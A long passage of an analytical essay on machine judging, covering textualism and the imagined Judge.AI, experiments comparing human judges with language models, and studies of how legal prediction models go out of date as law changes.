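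Judges may also come to see the machine's way of dividing up a problem as the natural one. They may trust the machine too much, lose practice in deciding for themselves, or fear more criticism for rejecting a recommendation than for accepting it. If the work becomes less interesting and carries less authority, different people may apply to be judges. Crootof's evidence about excessive trust comes largely from aviation and air defense, so we can't infer from it how large the effect would be in a court. Judges have more time than pilots, and the party that would lose under a recommendation has a strong reason to point out its flaws.

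If the judge had used a machine assistant, Miss Fox's lawyer could have argued that the machine's definition of a family was out of date. Pairing a person with a machine is therefore likely to work better where both sides have lawyers and the judge gives reasons than where an official approves hundreds of uncontested recommendations a day.

### Whether a machine could see that the law is wrong

In 1857 the US Supreme Court held in the Dred Scott case that black Americans could not be citizens. In Korematsu (1944), it upheld the wartime order that excluded Japanese Americans from much of the West Coast. Axios quotes the law professor Ryan Calo as saying that an algorithm "could've given us Dred Scott or Korematsu". He objects that the algorithm would still not detect its mistake decades later.

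Human judges have a worse record of correcting their own mistakes than Calo's point suggests. The Supreme Court never overruled Dred Scott; a civil war and constitutional amendments undid the decision. The court did not clearly repudiate Korematsu until 2018, long after all the justices who decided it had died. Neither correction depended on the judges in the majority realizing their mistake.

The human courts did produce disagreement. Two justices dissented in Dred Scott and three in Korematsu, and their opinions gave later critics arguments to build on. A court made up of copies of one program would produce no dissents unless its designers arranged for them. Valvoda and colleagues recommend keeping a variety of adjudicators, human or machine, mainly to avoid concentrated power and system-wide failures, but variety would also help preserve dissent.

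Calo's objection is strongest against systems that predict outcomes from past cases. Hasday's process route, which predicts how each judge would rule and adopts the majority view, is a clear example. If most judges would follow Gammans, the machine will follow it every time, even if the few judges ready to depart from it are the first to notice a real change. In human courts, such a judge sometimes decides a case, and a higher court can then consider whether the judge was right.

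The training data add to the problem because, as Valvoda and colleagues explain, collections of legal cases mostly contain text written by judges. The judge describes the facts after deciding who should win and cites precedents that support the result, so the precedents on which the losing side relied may be missing. Yet a new rule often begins as an argument that lost. Miss Fox won in 1975 on much the same point that Mr Ekins had lost on in 1950. A model trained without the losing arguments has less to work with when reconsidering them. Valvoda and colleagues suggest collecting the lawyers' written arguments too, though their aim is to build better tools for lawyers.

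Large language models, by contrast, are trained on text that includes dissents, academic criticism, political speeches and novels, and retrieval can add current news. They can write a good argument, with supporting authorities, that a court should abandon an old precedent, so it is no longer true that a machine can only repeat the legal conventions of its time. Valvoda and colleagues list the inability to make the moral and political decisions involved in developing the law as a technical problem, meaning one that better models could in theory solve. They also wrote that legal models could not give reasons for their decisions. Today's models give reasons at length, though the stated reasons may not be what produced the decision.

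A language model could write a persuasive opinion for Miss Fox and an equally persuasive one for her landlord, so its ability to argue for a change in the law does not show that it can decide correctly when to make one. Ian Kerr, a law professor whom Axios also quotes, drew on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to argue that a machine can learn how things are, but that working out how they should be takes a wider grasp of morality than it can learn.

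How much this matters depends on the case. In Miss Fox's case, the court asked whether an ordinary man would call her a member of the tenant's family. That is largely a question about what people think, and a machine with good, recent surveys might answer it at least as well as a judge. Without them, it would rely on mostly older training text, and later models might then learn from its decisions. In Korematsu, the court's job was to protect an unpopular minority. A machine that followed public opinion in 1944 would probably have upheld the exclusion order, as the human majority did. Better information about public attitudes would not have helped, because the minority needed protection from those attitudes.

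Some critics argue that no amount of reading would make a machine a good enough judge, because deciding what is fair between a landlord and a bereaved partner requires sharing the kind of life that the law governs, and a machine only has text about it. Valvoda and colleagues make the related point that a machine has no stake in the result, whereas a human judge has to live under the rules she makes and may notice from experience when they work badly. *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (van Grunsven, 2026) uses the philosopher Iris Murdoch's account of moral perception to argue that machine judging would interfere with the law's ability to help people see moral matters better.

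This argument has some merit, but it proves less than the critics claim. Few judges have faced eviction at 74. The rest learn what it is like from witnesses and lawyers, who could also tell a machine. If lived experience makes a large difference to decisions, a blind comparison of human and machine decisions should show it in cases where such experience matters. How a language model would decide these cases in court is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to test how strictly these models follow precedent.

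### Leaving legal change to other people

A machine that cannot develop the law might do little harm if someone else developed it. Valvoda and colleagues describe a proposal to automate the lowest courts, such as England's county courts, while experienced human judges would hear appeals and continue to make precedent. Re and Solow-Niederman consider a similar split within appeal courts, where people would make rules and machines would apply them, and they find the general idea of dividing the work attractive.

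Miss Fox might have done just as well under this arrangement. The machine would have ordered her out, she would have appealed, and the Court of Appeal would have let her stay. But appeal judges would generally have less information. When county court judges disagree with each other or with an old precedent, their rulings show that a question is unsettled. The county court judge in Gammans, for example, accepted Mr Ekins as family twenty-five years before the Court of Appeal took that view of Miss Fox. A single program used in every county court would give the same answer each time, and appeals would depend entirely on losing parties with the money and determination to bring them.

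Legislatures can also change the law, and they have a better claim than judges to settle large questions of policy, but they are often slow to address the problems of small groups. Parliament extended the tenancy rules to unmarried couples in 1988, thirteen years after the Court of Appeal decided for Miss Fox. If the courts had left the matter to Parliament, and Parliament had acted no sooner, similar couples would have kept losing their homes until then. The claim that nobody else would change the law is therefore too strong, but changes would probably come later, particularly for people with little political influence.

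Machines could also change the law too quickly. Valvoda and colleagues warn that if machines do make precedent, they may make and apply it so fast that nobody has time to challenge a bad rule before it has affected a great many people. They class this as an inherent risk, which would remain even if machines matched human ability. In areas such as land and contract law, where people rely on rules staying the same, a machine that readily changed the law to improve it could do more damage than one that never changed it.

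### Can evaluators select for change?

Volokh has an answer to much of this. Discussing wisdom and compassion, he writes that the Henry Test "lets us maximize whatever we want to maximize". Perhaps a machine can't be wise, but litigants need wise judgments, and evaluators can choose the contestant that produces them. The same method could select for the ability to develop the law. Examiners would include some cases where they thought an old precedent should give way and others where they thought it should stand, and would favor the machine that best told them apart. They would need both kinds, since a test with only the first would reward a machine that overturned every precedent.

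According to Axios, Volokh also accepts that courts may still need people to decide the cases in which the law has to develop. So he and his critics disagree less than they first appear to, at least about the highest courts. But someone would still have to spot those cases, and Miss Fox's case shows how easy they are to miss.

Kerr replies that a test of results misses what matters. "The process is the point of the exercise," he told Axios. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, a 2024 article in the Canadian Journal of Law & Jurisprudence, similarly objects that AI judgments lack a normative rationale, and concludes that courts should not delegate judging to AI. This may seem abstract to a litigant who only wants the right result, but it matters more when a ruling changes the law, because later courts and the public need to know why it changed and how far the change goes.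 If the written reasons are not what led the machine to its decision, they may be a poor guide to how it will decide the next case.

Re and Solow-Niederman's theory suggests an objection that I find harder for Volokh to answer.

Evaluators can select machines for anything they value, but value updating may change what they value. After twenty years of machine judging, retired judges might no longer consider mercy or discretion an important part of the job. They would choose machines that shared this view, and the test would show nothing wrong because the evaluators and the machine agreed. The paper makes much the same point about attempts to program equity into a machine, which would not stop people from losing interest in equity.

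There is still little evidence for such a change in values. A court system could reduce the risk by reserving some seats on the panel for people who still decide cases without a machine's help, as long as there are enough such people.

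## The view that an unchanging judge is an advantage

Volokh and his critics both assume that judging should eventually respond to social change. Many American lawyers think responding to social change is the legislature's job. Textualists hold that a judge should apply the words the legislature enacted, as an ordinary reader would understand them. On this view, if nobody amends a statute between 2030 and 2040, a machine that gives the same answer in both years has done what a judge should do, no matter how much public opinion has changed.

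### A country with one judge

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Jack Kieffaber takes this view to its extreme. He imagines a democratic republic founded in 2030, where elected legislators write the statutes and a state language model called Judge.AI applies them. Citizens can describe a planned act to Judge.AI and learn whether it is legal and why. The answer is binding, so a later prosecution for the same act would reach the same result. The country has no case law and hardly any lawyers. People would still check for software faults and obvious drafting errors, and juries might still decide the facts, because Kieffaber doubts that a machine could reliably tell when a witness is lying. He asks readers to assume that the system otherwise works.

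He then argues that a textualist has to call this country a utopia. Textualists defend their method by appealing to democracy, legitimacy or the Constitution, and Kieffaber thinks that each of these is really an appeal to predictability. Democracy does not guarantee good laws, because a majority can vote for almost anything, including the end of its own freedoms. But written laws at least let people know the rules before they act. Human judges make the law less predictable through bias, mistakes and disagreement about words such as "reasonable" that have no definite meaning. A single machine that decided every case and gave its answers in advance would remove nearly all of that uncertainty.

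Kieffaber argues that anyone who still dislikes Judge.AI must care about something else, such as mercy or tradition, and is only a "textualist until" that value is at stake. He does not claim that the system would be good. Justice Antonin Scalia, the best-known textualist, said that as a judge in Nazi Germany he would have had to resign, whereas Judge.AI would go on applying the law.

The weak point in Kieffaber's argument is the claim that textualists want only predictability. When a statute has no clear answer, he would let Judge.AI flip a coin, provided that citizens could learn the result before they acted and that it would not change afterwards. He adds that, on the same terms, even a machine that decided every case by coin flip would carry out the public's will better than today's courts, because voters could see each bad answer and have it changed. Few textualists would accept this,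 because until the legislature made that change, the coin flip would override words the legislature had already chosen. Textualists can consistently want a judge both to be predictable and to carry out democratic decisions.

Predictability doesn't require an unchanging judge either. Kieffaber's conditions would allow the machine's answers to change every January, as long as people heard about each change first and it didn't apply to what they had already done. Volokh's three-yearly replacement could meet those conditions if the court published the new machine's answers before using it. The argument does rule out a change that takes a litigant by surprise, as happened to Miss Fox's landlord, which went to court with a precedent in its favor and lost.

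Language models may also be less predictable than the hypothetical assumes. The law professor Jonathan Choi asked ChatGPT five legal questions, each rephrased 2,000 times, and the answers changed with the wording. If a citizen and a prosecutor describe the same act differently, the answer the citizen got in advance may not match the judgment. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Kieffaber can fairly reply that his country is imaginary and that the models are improving quickly. But a real court would have to test how much a model's answers vary with wording before it promised anyone a binding answer.

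### Leaving change to the legislature

Kieffaber admits that judge-made law may be better law. A court can adjust a rule when a situation arises that nobody foresaw, whereas a legislature has to imagine the situation beforehand or amend the statute afterwards. He thinks his republic would amend its statutes much more often, because citizens' questions would expose faults and legislators could no longer count on judges to correct them. He calls the result a "culture of amendment". Legal lock-in would be less of a problem, since Judge.AI would read the amended statute itself.

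This is a prediction about how legislators would respond to pressure, and existing legislatures give some reason to doubt it. Kieffaber himself points out that the text of the US Constitution has not changed since 1992, while law students' summaries of constitutional law grow every year. Courts have been adapting the law, and under Judge.AI legislators would have to do all of that work. He concedes that the present Congress would be "woefully ill-equipped" for it. A legislature that did keep up would create a different problem, because an answer given in advance would be useful only until the next amendment.

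Delay also harms particular people. Kieffaber's example is Max Cady, the villain of the film *Cape Fear*, who studies criminal law in prison to learn exactly how far he can terrorize a family without breaking the law. A company could similarly submit thousands of shady schemes to Judge.AI until one was ruled legal. Kieffaber answers that this would show the legislature which gaps to close, and that well-meaning people could search for them too. But the people harmed in the meantime would get nothing, whereas a human judge can sometimes help the first victim. Kieffaber leaves open how many ruined lives a perfected legal system would be worth.

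### A war crimes appeal

Kieffaber's machine is imaginary, but researchers have compared how closely real judges and language models follow the law. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Each judge saw one of four versions of the case, which differed in whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision or went against it, and in whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic.

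Spamann and Klöhn found that the precedent had no detectable effect, while judges upheld the lower court's decision at rates that differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention character.

With only about 16 judges on each side of a comparison, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points, so the study may have missed a moderate effect of the precedent. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap between the defendants.

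Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, which matched the law students in the same experiment and was the opposite of the judges. Posner and Saran then tried to make the model less of a formalist, meaning a judge who applies legal rules strictly and ignores everything else. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it outright to consider sympathy. Its responses mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant.

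The summary, which another language model drafted and the two researchers lightly edited, suggests that this formalism is "deeply embedded" in the model's architecture. Instructions failed to change it, but that is not enough to show that the architecture is the cause. Further training on decisions that gave weight to sympathy might well produce a different judge, and the researchers did not try this.

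GPT-4o may not support the textualist's case. It followed an earlier court's decision that Spamann and Klöhn describe as a weak precedent, whereas Kieffaber's Judge.AI would ignore precedent and read the statute afresh. If an old decision had misread the statute, a model that behaved like GPT-4o might repeat the misreading.

### A car accident between two states

Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, tested 61 federal judges on a more ordinary dispute, a car accident in which the judge had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Half of the versions put the judge in Wyoming, which has a fixed rule that the law of the place of the accident governs. The others put the judge in South Dakota, which uses a standard that favors the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experiment also varied where the accident happened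 and whether the facts made the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic.

Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that sympathy affected the judges' decisions, although by their account critics had warned that such standards would let judges decide in biased ways. They also found "at best weak evidence" that the law influenced decisions or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. Their 2021 draft was more confident about the difference between rules and standards. It also reports that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages.

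Sympathy made a large difference in the first experiment but no detectable difference in the second, which had almost twice as many judges. Together, the results are weak support for a general claim that human judges respond to sympathy. The evidence that judges depart from the law is stronger because it comes from both experiments.

Posner and Saran repeated the accident case with newer models in a 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every version, whether the rule or the standard applied. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the human judges, by contrast, reached inconsistent outcomes and occasionally made factual or legal errors.

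A perfect score means more under the rule than under the standard. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, as Klerman and Spamann did, but they accept that a judge who departs from it under a standard may simply be using the discretion the standard gives. So in the South Dakota versions, "no errors" means the models always chose the answer supported by a straightforward reading of the doctrine.

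### Competence or a missing skill

In the lecture, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He reasons that experienced judges are better at the job than students, and that, unlike students, they depart from the rules when following them would be unjust. If so, a model that never departs from the rules lacks something that judges learn from experience. He suggests this is because models learn from published opinions, which give the official justification for a decision and often leave out what really moved the judge.

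A textualist would reply that experience can also teach bad habits. A judge with life tenure has less reason to fear correction than a student sitting an exam. The written reasons in the war crimes experiment support this reply, because they did not mention the defendant's character even though it influenced the judges. If the judges thought character was a proper consideration, they could have said so and defended it. If they did not realize that it had influenced them, it's hard to call the influence a skill. Either way, the losing side could not have challenged it on appeal.

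The damages awards divide the two camps more sharply. A judge who ignores a cap may have misread the law, or may think that an injured person deserves full payment. Someone who believes that good judges soften harsh rules will see merit in the second motive. A textualist will consider it worse than a misreading, because the judge has overruled the legislature's decision about how much injured people should receive. More experiments of this kind would not settle the disagreement. Posner and Saran say that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on questions that have "stumped scholars for centuries".

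They disagree similarly about cases that could go either way. Kieffaber would let the machine flip its coin, since people would know the result in advance. Posner wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

None of this shows whether humans or machines are better at noticing social change. The sympathetic defendant did not represent a new social attitude that the law had yet to recognize. A judge could sympathize with him and still follow Gammans without questioning it.

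There is also evidence that models are more consistent than judges when the law allows a range of acceptable answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared criminal sentences and found that every model tested stayed closer to the judges' average than the judges themselves did. This does not show that the models are more accurate, because anyone who consistently gave sentences near the middle of the range would score well. But the consistency would still help defendants know what sentence to expect.

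### Fixed words and changing answers

Even a strict textualist needs up-to-date facts. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for negligence, which Kieffaber mentions as a rule that a judge simply made up. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that a legislature enacts this formula word for word, and a landlord has not fitted a carbon monoxide alarm. The alarm costs $60 a year, the yearly chance of a fatal leak is 1 in 100,000, and the loss would be $4 million. P × L is $40, so the landlord is not negligent. Ten years later alarms cost $10 a year, and a landlord who does exactly the same thing is negligent.

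Nobody has amended the statute, and its words mean what they always did. A machine that relied on the old price would get the case wrong. Retrieval could easily supply the new price, but L would be harder to retrieve, because it depends partly on how much people think a life is worth.

Standards such as "reasonable" and "cruel" depend more directly on present attitudes. Kieffaber thinks they are bad drafting and that strict enforcement would push legislatures to write more clearly. But legislatures often choose such words on purpose, because they can't list every situation in advance. A judge who applies "reasonable" according to attitudes at the time of enactment may be disobeying the legislature.

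Scalia accepted something close to this for the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements in "restraint of trade". He read the phrase as referring to the common law as it develops, rather than to the "static content" it had in 1890. Kieffaber objects that ordinary people then have to search through cases to find out what the statute prohibits. That does make the law less predictable, but it does not show that Scalia misread the Act.

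The usual way to reconcile textualism with examples like these is to say that a law's meaning is fixed while its applications can change. Lord Slynn took this approach to "family" in Mr Fitzpatrick's case. The constitutional scholar Jack Balkin, whom Kieffaber quotes, says the text binds later judges but its "original expected application" does not.

Judges can agree to keep a law's meaning fixed and still disagree about what it requires. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), three US Supreme Court justices all claimed to be applying the text of a 1964 law that prohibits employers from discriminating "because of" sex. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, took "sex" in its 1964 sense of biological sex. He reasoned that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but would accept the same attraction in a woman, has fired him partly because of his sex. Few people in 1964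 would have expected that result. In separate dissents, Justice Samuel Alito accused the majority of updating the law under a "textualist flag", and Justice Brett Kavanaugh accused it of reading the words too literally.

How much drift the textualist has to concede depends on why the answer changed. In the alarm example, and wherever else a standard refers to present attitudes, the textualist has to agree that the right decision is now different. If the machine receives only the facts of the dispute, that is concept drift, and freezing the machine makes it wrong. On Lord Slynn's approach, Miss Fox's case belongs here too. But if Gorsuch was right in Bostock, the answer had been the same since 1964, and examiners who relied on earlier court decisions would have marked a correct machine wrong. The textualist rejects only changes in which judges replace the legislature's test with one they prefer.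 In those cases, the frozen machine would be right because the drift would be in the human judges' decisions.

An unchanging judge therefore has a clear advantage mainly where a statute uses fixed quantities, such as a speed limit, a filing deadline or a minimum age. To apply a standard such as reasonableness, a machine would need to know what people think now. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports a study that compared chatbots' judgments of reasonableness with people's. The chatbots did well in some areas but showed "worrisome trends". Even a perfect match in 2026 would not show that the same chatbots would match people's views in 2036.

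Freezing a language model would not reliably preserve the meaning of a statute's words either. A textualist reads each statute in the English of its time, but a model blends usage from many years. Retraining it on newer text could change its reading of a 1964 statute without any vote in the legislature. Without retraining, it would lack data on how people used words when the legislature passed a 2050 statute. A court that took textualism seriously would have to give the model evidence of how people used the words when each statute was passed, as well as current facts for each dispute.

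## How fast models of court decisions go out of date

Whether a court should retest a machine judge every year, every three years or after each important ruling depends on how quickly the machine's decisions go wrong without updates. The most direct evidence comes from researchers who train programs to predict court decisions and then test them on later cases. Most of these programs are far simpler than the language models now proposed as judges, so we also need to know whether those models go out of date in the same way.

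### Why ordinary tests hide drift

Suppose researchers have a court's decisions from 2010 to 2020. The usual way to test a program is to shuffle all the cases together, train it on 90% of them and score it on the other 10%. This random split shows whether the program has learned anything, but it hides drift, because a program tested on a case from 2020 has already been trained on many others from that year and learned how the court was deciding then.

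A time-split test trains the program on earlier cases, such as those from 2010–2017, and scores it on later ones, such as those from 2018–2020. This is closer to how a machine judge would work, since it decides only cases that arrive after its training.

In early experiments on the European Court of Human Rights, a program that predicted whether the court would find a violation was right 75% of the time on average. Its average accuracy fell to between 58% and 68% when it had to predict later cases from earlier ones. A version that received only the judges' surnames was right 65% of the time. Judges on that court serve a single nine-year term, so whatever a program learns about them becomes useless within a decade.

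Prediction can also look easier than it is. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, by Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, points out that most studies claiming to predict decisions only classify judgments that courts have already made. Judges write up the facts in those judgments after deciding who wins. *JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, describes a system that instead uses documents the court publishes early in a case, often years before the decision. The system is retrained every month and predicts only the following month's cases. Even so, its designers call this "a hard task", according to COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law.

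### Two centuries of the US Supreme Court

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, tested a model on almost the whole history of the US Supreme Court. For each term from 1816 to 2015, they trained it only on earlier terms, then used it to predict whether the court would reverse the decision under review. They added a few new components to the model every term and rebuilt it from scratch when a justice joined or left. It predicted 70.2% of about 28,000 outcomes correctly.

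The model built by Katz and colleagues is only slightly more accurate than a rule that predicts whichever outcome was more common over the previous ten years, which is right 67.5% of the time. The researchers chose the ten-year period with hindsight, which favors the rule. They also tested a rule that predicts the more common outcome since the records began. For most of its history the court usually left decisions standing, but over the last 35 terms in the study it reversed 63% of the time. The second rule kept predicting that decisions would stand, and it did badly for about fifty years. Katz and colleagues calculate that it would take decades of unanimous reversals to change its prediction.

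More data can make a model worse if most of it is old. Even with yearly retraining, the main model lost its advantage over the ten-year rule under Chief Justice Roberts, who took office in 2005. It had beaten the simple rules over more than a century of decisions before that. Katz and colleagues could not tell whether the court had changed in some lasting way.

### Ukrainian courts before and during the war

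*Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) gives the most detailed measurement of how these models age. It divides about 428,000 civil and commercial decisions from Ukraine's public register into three periods. In the first, 2008–2013, courts worked normally. In the second, 2014–2021, Russia annexed Crimea, Ukraine lost courts in occupied territory, and the government reformed the judiciary. The third, 2022–2026, covers the full-scale invasion and martial law, which changed court deadlines and procedures.

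A model reads the facts section of a court decision and predicts whether the court granted the claim in full, granted it in part or dismissed it. Ovcharov tested four versions of XLM-R, a multilingual language model that is tiny by today's standards. Two were the general-purpose Base and Large versions, and two had first been trained on a large collection of legal texts. He trained each on one period and tested it on all three, reserving the most recent tenth of each period's cases for testing.

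The score is macro-F1. Each outcome gets a score based on what share of the model's predictions of it were right and what share of its actual cases the model found. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores, so rare outcomes count as much as common ones.

XLM-R Base, trained on cases from 2008–2013, scored 67.2 on cases from that period, 55.2 on those from 2014–2021 and 46.9 on those from 2022–2026. Outdated training explains only part of this 20.3-point fall. When Ovcharov trained the same model on 2022–2026 cases, it scored only 60.3 on that period, so the newest cases are harder even for a model trained on similar ones. About 7 of the 20 points therefore reflect harder cases, and about 13 reflect outdated training. For XLM-R Large, which fell 27 points, the figures are 9 and 18.

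| Model | Trained and scored on 2008–2013 | Trained on 2008–2013, scored on 2022–2026 | Trained and scored on 2022–2026 | Total fall | Loss from old training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Base | 67.2 | 46.9 | 60.3 | 20.3 | 13.4 |
| XLM-R Large | 68.2 | 41.0 | 59.1 | 27.2 | 18.1 |
| Legal-XLM-R Base | 49.1 | 37.9 | 56.3 | 11.2 | 18.4 |
| Legal-XLM-R Large | 54.2 | 42.0 | 56.2 | 12.2 | 14.2 |

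The last column shows that, compared with freshly trained versions of the same models, the two legal models lost about as much as the general ones. Ovcharov reports that the legal models decline less, and suggests that legal training gave them a more stable grasp of the material. But they started from a low score, which left less room to fall.

These splits are approximate. The paper reports two sets of same-period scores, which differ by up to about 3 points. The "fresh" model may also have been slightly out of date when tested, because its test cases come from the end of its period and its training cases are earlier.

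The middles of the first and last periods are about thirteen years apart, so a loss of 13 to 18 points averages a little over one point a year. That average is a poor basis for planning a court's tests, because much of the decline seems to have come with one event, the invasion. XLM-R Base trained on 2014–2021, the period just before the invasion, was already 11.9 points behind a fresh model on the newest cases. The version trained on 2008–2013 was only slightly further behind. Newer training data helped XLM-R Large more, reducing the gap from 18.1 points to 7.7. A model certified in 2021 could have been badly out of date a year later.

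### New models on old cases

Performance declines mostly when models are tested on cases newer than their training data. XLM-R Base trained on cases from 2022–2026 scored 69.3 on cases from 2008–2013, higher than the version trained on those earlier years. XLM-R Large trained on the recent cases matched the version trained on the older ones.

Ovcharov's explanation is that legal language is "additive". Legislatures introduce new rules and concepts but rarely abolish all the old ones, so recent decisions contain both. A model trained before the war has no examples of claims that failed because of martial law, whereas one trained during the war still has plenty of ordinary contract disputes. The scores for each outcome fit this explanation. When XLM-R Base moved from the oldest cases to the newest, its score fell by 21.8 points for dismissed claims but by only 10.4 for partly successful ones.

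If he is right, much of what he calls concept drift is input shift. If courts had reversed their old answers, a model trained on recent decisions should do badly on old ones. For example, a model that had learned from the Court of Appeal's ruling for Miss Fox would predict the opposite of what the court decided in Gammans. The general XLM-R models show no such loss on the oldest cases, which suggests that new kinds of cases and new wording hurt performance more than reversals did. Reversals that affected small groups could still be missed in the average.

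### Retraining in date order

Ovcharov also trained models on the three periods in sequence. A neural network trained this way may lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The general models avoided this when trained in date order. XLM-R Large's score rose from 41.6 to 60.6 on the newest cases, about what a model trained only on those cases achieves, and from 70.1 to 71.9 on the oldest. XLM-R Base also improved on both.

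When trained on cases from newest to oldest, XLM-R Base lost 14.3 points on the newest cases and XLM-R Large lost 12.2. A developer might unintentionally do something similar by adding a newly digitized archive of old judgments at the end of training. Even when trained in date order, the larger legal model lost 5.6 points on the oldest cases. Ovcharov ran each one only once or twice, so the exact figures could easily change if the experiments were repeated.

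Retraining recovered the performance lost to outdated training but did not make the newest cases any easier to predict. It also required up to 120,000 recent decisions by human judges.

### How far the Ukrainian figures reach

War is an extreme change, and most countries' law probably changes more slowly. Ovcharov also trained XLM-R Base on Swiss cases before the Ukrainian ones. Its scores rose in every period, but they still fell 21.3 points from the oldest period to the newest. He concludes that drift comes from the way legal language develops and isn't peculiar to one country. But the experiment didn't measure how fast Swiss law changes, so it supports only the narrower claim that Swiss cases don't prepare a model for changes in Ukraine.

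The models were also weak. They processed about 512 fragments of words from each case, and XLM-R splits many Ukrainian legal terms into several fragments. A much simpler program that counts words, giving more weight to unusual ones, averaged 79.8 on same-period tests, while the best XLM-R model averaged 64.7. Ovcharov thinks the word counter may benefit from phrases that reveal the outcome. If so, some of the decline could come from changes in how judges write rather than in what they decide. The word counter's score also fell over time, by 27.9 points.

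These programs try to match what courts did, which isn't the same as judging well. A perfect model of English county courts in 1974 would have predicted that Miss Fox would lose her home. If its accuracy had dropped after 1975, that would have shown that the courts had changed, but someone would still have had to decide whether the change was for the better.

### Language models and amended statutes

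Current language models show part of this decline. On their own, they do badly when an answer depends on an amendment passed after their training cut-off. But they recover much of the loss when software gives them the right version of the statute, which XLM-R had no way to use.

In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 115 questions about German statutes amended after November 1, 2024. They deliberately chose two models whose training had ended before then. In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. Until the end of 2024, the objection had to be in writing and signed, but from January 2025 an email was enough.

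Without help, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24%. Neither gave any answer with fully correct reasoning. Claude declined to answer 22 times, while ChatGPT never did. When the software supplied only the provisions in force on the date of the events, the two models reached the right outcome on 83% to 87% of questions, but only about half of their answers had fully correct reasoning. Ordinary web search helped much less: ChatGPT reached the right outcome on 47% of questions and Claude on 63%.

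Prior and colleagues picked amendments that changed the answer, and most cases in a given year don't depend on a recent amendment, so these figures don't mean that the models would get most German cases wrong. Newer models will have learned these amendments during training, but not changes made after that training.

Thai court decisions give a better idea of how often statutory changes matter. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 156,650 decisions and found that 51% cited a provision that had since been amended or repealed. Many of the amendments made no practical difference. One replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" in a rule on dividing property after a divorce, without changing the couple's shares.

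To measure the effect of using the wrong version of a law, researchers gave 13 models the provisions that the court had relied on, sometimes as they stood at the time and sometimes as they stand today. The newer text was the wrong one here, the reverse of the usual problem. Graders scored the answers out of 10 on the scale that Thai bar examiners use. Scores were 0.45 points lower with the wrong version when the amendment had changed the relevant rule, but no lower when it had changed only the wording. When the provision had since been repealed, leaving no current text to give the models, scores were 0.79 points lower.

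The effect on verdicts was smaller still. With the correct text, the models agreed with the court in 59.2% of answers on amended law and 58.4% on repealed law. With today's text, the figures were 57.6% and 53.9%. These drops are smaller than those in the Ukrainian results, but the models were often wrong even with the correct text, so their agreement had less room to fall. Better models lost more points when given the wrong version, up to 1.35 on repealed law. A court that buys a more capable machine may therefore need to take more care to keep its statutes up to date.

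Akarajaradwong and colleagues also ranked 33 models, including several released in the autumn of 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 came first, scoring 7.78 out of 10 when it could search the law in force and 7.40 from memory alone. These scores are impressive because the cases go back to 1949 and many depend on repealed law. But models can learn old statutes from their training text, and recalling those doesn't help with an amendment passed after they were trained.

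A model given the new statute may still not change its answer. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 31 types of statutory change, such as adding a condition or altering a sentence. The models were reliable when a revision should have left the outcome unchanged but struggled when it required a different one, a weakness that an overall accuracy score could easily hide. They also did better when a change was explicit than when different wording implied it.

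Few tests would reveal that a model's knowledge of the law is out of date. *CALRK-Bench* (2026), a test of Korean legal reasoning, notes that most legal benchmarks take the governing rule as fixed. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 benchmarks and found none that graded whether a model had used the right version of the law. Answer keys also go out of date. Their earlier benchmark used Thai statutes from 2024, and two years later 2.3% of its citations were outdated. A court that reused an old certification test without checking it could fail a machine whose answers were correct under current law.

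### New law applied to old facts

A model can also err by applying a law that is too new. Courts usually apply the law that was in force when the events happened, so they keep using an old statute for years after it is replaced. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in January 2021. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 51,956 judgments issued in 2022–2024, half of them under the old statutes. The models had to name the correct version of the provisions that applied.

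All nine models scored above 70% when the Code applied and below 25% when an older statute did. Applying the Code to a case governed by older law accounted for 69% to 94% of their errors. Yet the same models could usually identify which statute a passage came from, and they correctly answered more than 80% of general questions about which law applies when, so they were failing to apply what they had learned. A brief reminder to consider when the events took place raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14% to about 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 improved much less, from about 2% to between 10% and 13%.

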